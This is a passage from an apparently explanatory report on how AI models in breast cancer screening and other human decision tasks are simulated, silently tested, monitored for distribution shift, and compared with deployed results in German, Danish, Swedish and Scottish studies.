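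Hemmer and colleagues attribute the better performance to greater self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do the task. But easier photographs could raise both accuracy and self-efficacy without either causing the other.

Recorded decisions can mislead if a person judges the same case differently depending on the cases around it. In visual searches, people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This can happen because they require stronger evidence before reporting a target. In the earlier example of 1,000 mammograms, 1% of all the women had cancer, but 2.25% of those the model referred did. Suppose a faint sign is twice as common in women with cancer as in women without it, both overall and among the referred women. A woman with this sign has a 2.0% chance of cancer if the radiologist sees everyone, but a 4.4% chance if the radiologist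 sees only referred women. A radiologist who recalls women with at least a 3% chance would clear her in the first case and recall her in the second. The recorded decisions would then understate both how many cancers the radiologist finds and how many healthy women she recalls.

Reader studies with extra cancers can have the same problem on a larger scale. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the women had cancer. After reweighting to a more realistic 0.6%, they estimated that double reading by radiologists would recall 16.8% of women. The recall rate in Warren and colleagues' human arm was 4.2%. The lack of an arbitration panel may explain part of the gap, but readers who keep seeing cancers may also flag more cases. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers but doesn't correct for this change in behaviour.

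None of these experiments isolates the prevalence effect. Researchers could do so by placing the same mammograms in two lists, one with many cancers and one with few, and having the same readers judge both lists some months apart. A hospital could then use the difference in their judgements on those mammograms to adjust its recorded decisions.

### Effort, workload and practice

People can also change how hard they work depending on the AI's estimate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. The researchers estimate that the reduced time lowered the quality of people's own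 information only slightly.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters who had high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with lower-quality AI. An analyst who combined the recruiters' earlier decisions with the better model would not have expected this result.

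Even a conscientious person may do worse when there is too much to read. In Warren and colleagues' study, readers arbitrated in batches of ten, outside their normal working hours. The study therefore measured how well they arbitrate, but not how well the first centre's staff would do with 2.4 times as many arbitrations in an ordinary week.

People can also learn from working with a model. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 people to predict how likely defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. One group never saw the model's prediction, and another always did. A third group saw it only when it was likely to be more accurate than the person's, according to a rule learned from 6,250 recorded predictions. In the two groups with advice, people first gave their own prediction and could revise it if they were then shown the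 model's.

| Group | First predictions at least as accurate as the model's | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.5% | |
| Advice every time | 58.0% | 30.5% |
| Advice at random times | 56.8% | 68.3% |
| Advice when the rule expected it to help | 62.5% | 73.5% |

People made their first prediction about each defendant before seeing any advice, so the higher figures in the groups with advice suggest that people in those groups had learned from the model's predictions about earlier defendants. Decisions recorded before a model is introduced may understate how well the same people can decide later.

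The last column supports McLaughlin and Spiess's warning about the whole rule. People accepted less than a third of the advice when they always received it, but more than two thirds when it came at random times. Giving advice only some of the time seems to have mattered more than choosing the right moments to give it. An acceptance rate measured under one rule could therefore be badly wrong for another.

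The learned rule correctly chose whether to advise in 74.1% of the new cases, so recorded predictions were a reasonable basis for designing it. People's final predictions also scored higher on average with this rule than with constant advice (0.781 against 0.770, where 1 is perfect).

### Predicting responses from a first experiment

Running an experiment for every possible routing rule would be impractical, so Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured once how people respond to the AI's estimates, then used the results to predict how other arrangements would perform. Their method has four steps.

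1. Calibrate the AI's probabilities.
2. Show people these probabilities and measure V(x), the share of their answers that are right when the AI's stated probability is x.
3. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
4. Let the AI decide where it does better, and give people the rest.

These are three of the values they estimated in the first experiment.

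| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see this probability are right | Following the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure, but when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called certainly true, 16% were false.

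Radiologists may make a similar mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own assessments. If both are based on the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's prediction adds less evidence than an independent one would. People can therefore neglect a model's good advice in some cases and show automation bias in others, so an analyst needs to measure their response at each level of the model's confidence.

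Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used V(x) to predict the accuracy of five arrangements. In two of them, the AI decides the statements it is confident about.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability for each statement | 75.1% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of their statements that are true | 74.8% |
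| People | AI's probability for each statement | 73.5% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 73.2% |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 67.3% |

For example, they predicted the second row from the fact that 57% of the statements left to people were true. People who see an AI probability of 57% are right 64% of the time, so people who know only that 57% of the statements are true should be right equally often. The calculation assumes that accuracy depends only on the stated probability, not on why people believe it.

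In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), the researchers announced in advance the five arrangements and a plan to recruit 2,000 people. In the second experiment, every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. As predicted, people without AI assistance did significantly worse than those who saw the AI's probabilities. Showing people the AI's opinion made no clear difference once the AI was itself deciding the cases it was confident about.

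This is encouraging because four of the five arrangements were new. But an error of 1.6 points is as large as the predicted difference between the first and third rows. The method can reliably identify a large improvement, though choosing between two similar arrangements may still require a direct test.

An organisation can also reuse V(x) when it changes its model. The participants had worked with GPT-4o, released in 2024. The researchers replaced its probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and estimated that the best arrangement would now be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The estimate required no new participants, but it assumes that people respond to a stated probability in the same way whichever model produced it.

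The same approach can bring other changes in behaviour into a simulation if an organisation measures them first.

| What changes | What to measure | How to use it in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Decisions on the same cases in lists with different shares of positives | Adjust the recorded rates of missed cases and false alarms |
| Knowledge of the model's view | Decisions with the view shown, hidden or explicitly withheld | Use the accuracy measured under the planned display |
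| Effort | Time and accuracy at each level of model confidence | Replace average times and error rates |
| Workload | Accuracy on quiet and busy days | Replay cases in order and vary accuracy with the queue |

A small experiment gives only a rough estimate of each change. For example, a hospital needs about 1,100 decisions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, and usually more if each person makes many of the decisions. As with artificial decision-makers, the hospital can then check whether the preferred rule changes across the plausible range of each estimate.

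### Real stakes and months of use

The participants' decisions in these experiments did not affect any patient, defendant or job applicant. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians received a $50 gift card for a survey that took about 20 minutes. Warren and colleagues' readers used their usual workstations, but no woman's care depended on their decisions. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. A real panel might accept more of a model's flags for fear of missing a cancer, or fewer if the assessment clinic were full.

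Most participants were also new to working with AI. Only one of Warren and colleagues' 22 readers had used it before, although all trained on 100 cases that showed the model's decision and the right answer. At the end, 15 of the 21 who completed a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the model. After a year of use, readers might accept more of its correct flags or lose patience with its false alarms.

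Jabbour and colleagues found weak evidence that clinicians' experience with such tools matters. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

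How quickly people adapt probably depends on how soon they learn whether they were right. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement. But a screening panel that overrules a model may not find out for three years, until the woman's next mammogram, that the model had correctly flagged a cancer.

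## Silent runs on live cases

In a silent run, a service sends each new case to the model but withholds the output from the people deciding the case. They decide as they would without the model, so its mistakes harm nobody. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this step between developing a medical model and testing it in a clinical trial.

A silent run tests the model on current cases, through the data connections it would use in practice. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, it can reveal whether the required inputs arrive reliably, whether the model has to exclude more cases than expected, and whether delays make the model impractical. People still decide every case, including those the model would clear, so an analyst can repeat the offline simulation with fresh recorded decisions. But they don't see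 the model's output and so can't react to it. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent run therefore cannot directly establish that a model reduces pathologists' workload.

### What the simulation predicted

Kelly and colleagues tested the same model on past mammograms and then in a silent run. On the 115,973 past mammograms, the model's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It would have recalled 6.5% of women, while the first reader recalled 5.5%. At women's first screenings, when readers have no earlier mammogram for comparison, the model would have recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first reader.

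They then simulated using the model in place of the second reader.

| | Two human readers | First reader and model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in single readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The last row counts each arbitration as five readings, so the extra arbitrations used up about a fifth of the time the model saved. The totals also include two human readings for each woman whose mammogram the model could not process.

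The simulated cancer detection rate rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, for services that arbitrate every recall, and by 20.2% for services that arbitrate only disagreements. Kelly and colleagues had no arbitration decisions for the new disagreements, so they had to count a cancer as detected if it reached arbitration or the clinic, even if the panel would have dismissed it. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, arbitration by real readers removed most of the model's lead. The 17.7% is better understood as the increase in cancers that a panel would have the chance to recall.

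### The same ranking, too many recalls

The silent run took place at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024 and included 9,266 women. The model returned its result a median of 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading came after about two days. A service could therefore use the model's score to decide who reads a mammogram without delaying the readers.

The model ranked the live cases just as well as the old ones, with an AUC of 0.98 on both when Kelly and colleagues used comparable labels. But it recalled far too many women. The researchers had wanted its recall rate to be at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and predicted arbitrations to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After about two weeks they raised the threshold at both services.

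| | First threshold | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, model's recall rate | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Service 1, first reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, model's recall rate | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Service 2, first reader's recall rate | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought service 1 just within the target for recalls, but service 2 was still 5.3 points above its first reader. The two columns also cover different women, and more of those screened in the second period had cancer.

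A threshold can become wrong while the AUC stays the same, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of women without cancer follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags the top 5% of them. Women with cancer score 2.9 standard deviations higher on average, which gives an AUC of 0.98 and a sensitivity of about 90%. New mammography machines then raise every woman's score by 0.4 standard deviations. The order doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.98, but the old threshold now flags about 11% of women without cancer, and sensitivity rises to about 95%. Raising the threshold by 0.4 standard deviations restores the original results.

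Researchers call this kind of change between the old and new data a distribution shift. Kelly and colleagues had set the first thresholds on 2016 data. They list newer machines, changes in how people read and a different mix of cases as likely causes of the shift.

An analyst could have predicted the problem by breaking down the simulation results by machine. Most of the past mammograms came from an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and the model's recall rate on those was 6.3%. On the 4,692 from a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, it was 10.9%, close to the rates in the silent run.

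The researchers had to adjust the thresholds using recall rates because they did not yet know which women had cancer. A recall rate can show that a threshold is too low for the available staff, but not how many cancers a higher threshold would miss. The whole run included only 73 cancers, all found by routine screening within three months, so it could not measure that number precisely.

### When moving the threshold is not enough

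Kwong and colleagues did a silent run of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on held-out data but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent run, meaning it ranked them no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney.

The new patients were younger, and a different share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, but those in the silent run were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84 without any retraining. After they retrained the model on both sets of images, its AUC was 0.92 in a second silent run. The researchers could not have found this fault by simulation on the original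 files or fixed it by changing the threshold.

A model may also fall between these two cases, ranking well on some machines and badly on others. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms and compared a single threshold of 23 out of 100 with a separate threshold for each machine.

| Machine | Flagged, single threshold | Sensitivity, single threshold | Separate threshold | Flagged, separate threshold | Sensitivity, separate threshold |
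|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised overall sensitivity. On the Philips machine, the model still found far fewer cancers than the radiologists, whose sensitivity there was 94.3%, although most of the labels came from the radiologists' own findings. Blum and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too few Philips images and suggest that a service might have to stop using a model on such a machine. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which included only 35 cancers from the Philips machine, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

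A correction that works for one model may be wrong for another. Blum and colleagues' model needed a lower threshold on the Philips machine than on the GE one. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for three models tested on Swedish mammograms. Thresholds set on Philips images were too strict for GE images and reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. Using thresholds from GE images on Philips images raised detection by 11% to 33%, but raised false positives by 63% to 442%.

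### Cases the model never scores

A simulation usually starts from cases that the model can process. Exclusions removed 7% of women from Kelly and colleagues' retrospective data and about 15% of the 10,878 cases in the silent run. Those excluded from the silent run included women with implants or non-standard images and some who were not attending for routine screening.

In GEMINI, a Scottish study, the largest loss of cases came from an old coding error that ended a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error kept the mammograms of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, from reaching the model. The model then rejected a further 1,260 examinations, about 10% of those it received.

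These women still need two human readers, which reduces any benefit. GEMINI's main estimate is that the model could reduce human readings by up to 31% among the women whose mammograms it read. The reduction would be about 28% across everyone whose images the service sent, and would have been about 20% if the coding error had continued.

The women affected by the error had nearly the same cancer detection and recall rates as the others, so losing them probably did not bias the results. Leaving out women whose mammograms the model cannot read could bias the results, because implants or extra images may also affect how hard a mammogram is to judge. A service should therefore report results separately for readable cases and for all cases.

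### GEMINI: one live arm and 16 simulations

GEMINI combined a silent run with a live test on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. As usual, two people read every mammogram and a third settled any disagreement. None of them saw the model's output. If they decided not to recall a woman the model would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram again, with the suspicious regions outlined.

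The senior readers reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the review increased detection by 10.4%.

Routine screening had cleared all 11 women, so a simulation using the recorded decisions would have counted none of these cancers. The live arm provided the missing recall decisions and test results. The other 1,290 flagged women were not tested, and their three-year follow-up is not yet available, so we don't know how many cancers the senior readers wrongly dismissed. The count of 11 is also small, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 20, or 0.5 to 1.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

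Some of the gain may come from the extra review itself. The senior readers had instructions to recall women with even subtle signs of cancer, and no comparison group of unflagged women received the same review. Still, the readers rejected 96% of the model's flags, and 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. In over half of the rejected cases, comparison with an earlier mammogram, which the model could not use, showed no notable change.

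de Vries and colleagues had specified 17 ways of using the model before they collected any data. Only the extra review at one threshold ran live. They simulated the others from the silent output, sometimes together with the live results. In their main triage arrangement, the model replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that a woman should not be recalled. These are four of the 17 arrangements, compared with routine double reading.

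| Arrangement | Cancers found | Recall rate | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra review of the model's flags (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
| Model replaces second reader when both clear the woman | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both of the above (the primary arrangement) | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |
| Model replaces second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |

The figures in the table are based on one person doing each extra review, but in the live arm two or three people did each one. The primary arrangement would save 25% of readings with two reviewers and 19% with three. These estimates are better because nobody tested whether a single reviewer would have found the same 11 cancers.

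The "no change" in the second row is also less certain than it sounds, because missing none of 106 cancers is compatible with missing up to about 3% in the long run.

de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation "implicitly assumes that changes in workload do not affect reader performance". They also say that they could not fully assess how people would change their behaviour if the model were in use. A first reader who knows that the model will often provide the only second opinion might become more careful, or might rely on the model to catch mistakes.

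Even a silent run may affect people, because they usually know about it. GEMINI's routine readers found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in earlier data from the same site, and recalled slightly fewer women. De Vries and colleagues suggest that awareness of the study may have improved their reading, although ordinary variation or longer gaps between screenings after the pandemic could also explain the difference.

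### How many cases reveal a shift

A service can detect a change in recall rate much sooner than a change in sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only on the few women with cancer. The table shows roughly how many mammograms a service needs for an 80% chance of detecting each change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that the service knows the old rate exactly and that screening finds eight cancers per 1,000 women.

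| Change in the model's results | Cancers needed | Mammograms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate rises from 6.5% to 11% | | 280 |
| Recall rate rises from 6.5% to 7.5% | | 5,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 86 | 11,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | 316 | 40,000 |

The 73 cancers in Kelly and colleagues' study were therefore too few to reliably detect even a ten-point fall in sensitivity. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* describes an eight-month silent run in South Birmingham that included 78 cancers among the women whom human readers recalled.

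Checking particular groups of women takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate of screen-detected cancers in their own retrospective data it would take about 20,000 to 26,000. One service might need many years to screen that many women from a small ethnic group.

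Comparing two systems on the same women can take fewer cases, because only the cancers on which the systems differ affect the result. GEMINI's researchers expected routine screening and their primary arrangement to agree on 95% of cancers. They calculated that, if their expectations were right, 65 cancers would give them a 91.5% chance of showing that the primary arrangement found at most 10% fewer cancers than routine screening.

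Weekly figures can mislead in either direction. If a service screens 400 women a week and the model's true recall rate is 6.5%, chance alone will usually produce weekly rates anywhere between 4% and 9%. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up small excesses over time:

new total = max(0, old total + today's recalls − allowance)

For example, a service might screen 100 women a day, expect the model to recall 6.5 of them and set the allowance at 8.75. At the normal rate, the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the rate rises to 11%, the total grows by an average of 2.25 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 18 after about eight days. Halving the limit would halve the delay but cause more false alarms. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) evaluates such charts by their false alarm rate and their delay in detecting a real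 change.

Plotting the human readers' recall rate for the same women helps explain an alarm. If both rates rise, more of the women screened that month may have had suspicious mammograms. If only the model's rate rises, a problem with the images or the data connection is more likely. Neither chart will show that the model is missing more cancers if it recalls as many women as before, so the service still has to collect outcomes.

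### What to recheck after a change

A single test may not show how often equipment changes. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 British mammography systems and found seven machine models, each running two to seven versions of the manufacturer's software. Services also used different image-processing settings, and Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose. They cite an earlier study in which a software upgrade made an AI model recall several times as many women, although people could hardly see any difference in the images. For this reason, GEMINI's researchers paused all changes to their machines during the study, but a service could not do that indefinitely.

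Testing a model on several manufacturers' machines does not rule out such problems. Sharma and colleagues found that their model had a specificity of 89.2% to 89.9% on three makes of machine in one British region, but an upgrade can change how a machine behaves. Old collections also contain few images from recent software. One software version of the older Lorad Selenia accounted for 45.8% of the roughly 40,000 examinations in the collection described in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*.

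Updates to the model also matter, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that vendors issue them regularly. A model update is easier to test than an upgrade to the mammography machine, because a service can run the old and new versions of the model on the same stored mammograms with known outcomes. After a machine upgrade, the stored images no longer represent what the model will receive, so the service has to wait for new ones.

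| What changed | What to recheck first |
|---|---|
| Model version | Scores, recalls and cancers found by both versions on the same labelled mammograms |
| Machine, its software, image processing or dose | Scores and recall rate for that machine before and after the change |
| File format or data connection | Whether the same image gets the same score by the old and new routes |
| Readers or arbitration custom | Human recall and arbitration rates, then the simulation with new recorded decisions |

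Each image file records the machine's software version and many of its settings, although manufacturers store some of them in different places. A service can therefore detect changes automatically and start a new check whenever one appears. If the check shows that the scores have moved, the service can withhold the model's output again while it collects enough cases to set a new threshold.

A service also has to monitor any cases that the model clears alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the chest X-rays that the model has called normal. In breast screening, the sample would have to be large because few of the cleared women have cancer. If one cleared woman in 1,000 had a cancer that a reader could see, a random sample of 1,000 women's mammograms would include no such cancer about 37% of the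 time.

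## Deployed systems compared with what simulation predicted

A silent run cannot show how people respond to a model, so evidence of that comes from services that acted on the model's output. Breast screening services in Germany, Denmark and Sweden did so after researchers had simulated similar arrangements on past cases. None adopted exactly the simulated rule, so differences between the predicted and actual results can have several causes.

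Leibig and colleagues' simulation provides the forecast for Germany, and PRAIM, a study of routine screening by Eisemann and colleagues, provides the result. In the Capital Region of Denmark, researchers first simulated a rule on 114,421 screenings from 2014 and 2015. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, later compared screening before and after the region adopted a model. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) chose a threshold on past mammograms and tested it in ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports the first results of MASAI, a randomised trial in and around Malmö. The closest forecast for MASAI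 is a simulation by Balta and colleagues, summarised in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*.

| | Germany | Denmark | Stockholm | Malmö |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rule | Model decides confident cases, one radiologist reads the rest | Model clears low scores and recalls very high ones, two radiologists read the rest | Model replaces the second reader | One reader for scores 1 to 7, two for 8 to 10 |
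| Rule on live cases | Two radiologists read every case, with "normal" tags and alerts | One reader for likely normal cases, two with AI support for the rest | Two radiologists and the model read every case | One reader for scores 1 to 9, two for 10, all with AI support |
| Cancers found, predicted | +3% for one radiologist | −1.5% | +2% | no change |
| Cancers found, observed | +17.6% | +18% | +4% | +20% |
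| Recalls, predicted | specificity +1.0 point for one radiologist | −19% | | −11.8% |
| Recalls, observed | −2.5% | −20.5% | −4% | +5% |
| Human readings, predicted | none for 63% of normal cases | −62.6% | one of two first readings saved | −32.6% |
| Human readings, observed | none saved | −33.5% | none saved during the trial | −44.3% |
| Another difference | Radiologists chose when to use the model | Longer gap between screenings | Panel also saw cases that only the second reader flagged | Readers knew each woman's risk score |

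The observed Stockholm figures compare one radiologist and the model with two radiologists.

Three of the four services found 17% to 20% more cancers. None of the simulations had predicted this, and their designs made such a prediction unlikely. Balta and colleagues' rule only removes readings from a recorded double reading, so it cannot find a cancer that both readers missed, and the best possible forecast was no change. The Danish and Stockholm forecasts partly reflected targets the researchers had set. The Danish researchers chose a threshold for automatic recall that matched the radiologists' sensitivity, and the Stockholm researchers chose theirs to find 2% more cancers. The larger increases must come from something the simulations left out, such as readers responding to the model, or from differences between the groups of women.

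Workload is easier to predict. If a rule gives a share s of cases one reading instead of two, the number of initial readings falls by a fraction s/2. In MASAI, 92% of women had scores of 1 to 9, which implies a fall of 46%. The actual fall was 44.3%, counting consensus meetings and the few cases that the model could not score. The share s depends only on the model's scores, so a silent run is enough to measure it.

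### Alerts and tags in German screening

PRAIM included 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had reported on her mammogram in the model's viewing software, and in the control group if neither had. After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

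The model's outputs were close to what its developers had planned. They had used past German data to set its thresholds so that it would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and raise an alert on 1.5%. On live cases, it tagged 56.7% as normal and raised an alert on 1.5%. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that screening found had been tagged normal.

Radiologists' responses differed much more from the simulation, which assumed that they accept every alert. These are the numbers for the AI group.

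| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert displayed, because a radiologist had called the mammogram unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Woman had cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and the consensus conferences then recalled half of the women whose alerts were accepted. Of those recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

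Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts flagged a real cancer. If cancer were as common among them as among the accepted alerts, there would be about 219 cancers, but the true number is probably lower because radiologists presumably rejected the less convincing alerts. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

They also say that without the alerts, screening would have missed the 204 cancers. This may be too strong, because an alert appears when one radiologist calls a mammogram unsuspicious, and the other radiologist might have flagged that mammogram independently.

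The normal tags weren't a clean test of the simulation either, because radiologists still read the mammograms tagged normal. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 of these mammograms to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women. Twenty of the recalled women, or one in 95, had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues used these records to simulate what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. An important advantage of this forecast over the original is that it uses decisions radiologists made with the software available.

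The simulation could still miss some of the harm, because the tag may have made radiologists less careful and the simulation cannot count cancers they overlooked as a result. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group, a borderline statistically significant difference. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20. The missing 16 would equal 1% of all cancers found in that group, so the possible loss seems small.

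About 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman.

### Radiologists chose when to use the software

Some PRAIM radiologists used the new software to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because the new software at first lacked a synchronised zoom, and because consensus conferences were easier when all the readers had made their marks in the same viewer. This switching left the control group with more of the suspicious mammograms, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

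An invented example shows how much this can matter. The software has no effect on detection here.

| | Read with the software | Read without it | Cancers found per 1,000, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,800 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Not tagged normal | 1,600 | 2,400 | 15 |

Radiologists used the software mainly for normal mammograms, which is the only reason it seems to miss most cancers in a simple comparison. That comparison gives 24 cancers in 6,400 women with the software (3.75 per 1,000) and 36 in 3,600 without it (10 per 1,000).

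Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. The analyst estimates the chance e that radiologists will read a given mammogram with the software. In the example, e is 80% for tagged mammograms and 40% for the others. Each mammogram read with the software gets a weight of 1 − e, and each one read without it gets e. Each of the four groups in the table then has a total weight of 960, so the detection rate is 7.5 per 1,000 with or without the software.

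In PRAIM, e depended on the tag and on which radiologists had read the mammogram. Weighting reversed one result, the difference in recall rate. Before weighting, the rate was 16% higher in the AI group than in the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). After weighting, it was 2.5% lower in the AI group. The most likely explanation is that radiologists who recalled many women also used the software more.

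Weighting can correct only for the factors it includes. This analysis treated all mammograms without a normal tag alike, although some were far more suspicious than others. Before weighting, 3.7% of the untagged mammograms in the AI group had scores high enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This gap would make the software look better than it is, unless differences between radiologists explain the gap.

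Eisemann and colleagues checked for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, in which the true effect is zero. It showed a 0.8% increase in detection, but the interval was wide (−9.9% to +11.6%). A bias at the top of that range would account for about two thirds of the measured 17.6% increase. Other checks were more reassuring. The estimated increase was 19.0% after adjusting for each radiologist separately, and it stayed at 17.6% when age, breast density and screening round were added to the original adjustment.

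The weights also give little influence to radiologists who used the software for nearly every mammogram or for hardly any, so the effect might be different if a service required everyone to use it. The developers updated the model three times during the study, so the results don't describe one fixed version.

### A longer gap between Danish screenings

In the Danish simulation, the model alone cleared every mammogram with a score below 5 out of 10. The region adopted a more cautious rule, under which one senior radiologist still read the likely normal mammograms, which were those scoring up to 5 until May 2022 and up to 7 after that. This difference in rules explains most of the gap between the predicted saving of 62.6% and the actual 33.5%. Balta and colleagues simulated a rule much closer to the region's, with one reader for scores of 1 to 7, and predicted a saving of 32.6%.

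False positives fell by 32%, compared with 25.1% in the Danish simulation. One reader produces fewer false positives than two, and the readers may also have trusted the low scores.

The increase in detection, from 0.70% to 0.82% of women, is harder to interpret because the median gap between a woman's screenings also grew by 17.5%, from 845 days before the change to 993 days after it. If the number of cancers present at screening grew in proportion, the longer gap alone would account for nearly all of the 18% increase in detection. Its real contribution is probably smaller, because more cancers would also cause symptoms before the next appointment.

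However, the share of cancers measuring 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%, when more time to grow should have made them larger. This suggests that the model did help radiologists find cancers earlier, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from everything else that changed.

### Stockholm: three readers for every woman

In 2020, Dembrower, Wåhlin and colleagues simulated a screening rule for Stockholm under which radiologists would not read the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. Leaving 60% unread would have missed none of the cancers that screening had found, and leaving 80% unread would have missed 2.6%. The rule would also give women with the highest scores a more sensitive examination, even if radiologists had cleared them. The top 5% included 27% of the women who later had interval cancers, but the simulation couldn't show how many of those cancers the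 examination would have found.

ScreenTrustCAD tested a different arrangement, so its results cannot confirm these figures. Two radiologists and the model each assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to the others' results. A panel then discussed every woman whom any of the three had flagged. The researchers recorded which readers had flagged each woman, so they could count the cancers that each combination of readers would have sent to the panel.

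| Who reads first | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the model | 261 |
| Model alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the model | 269 |

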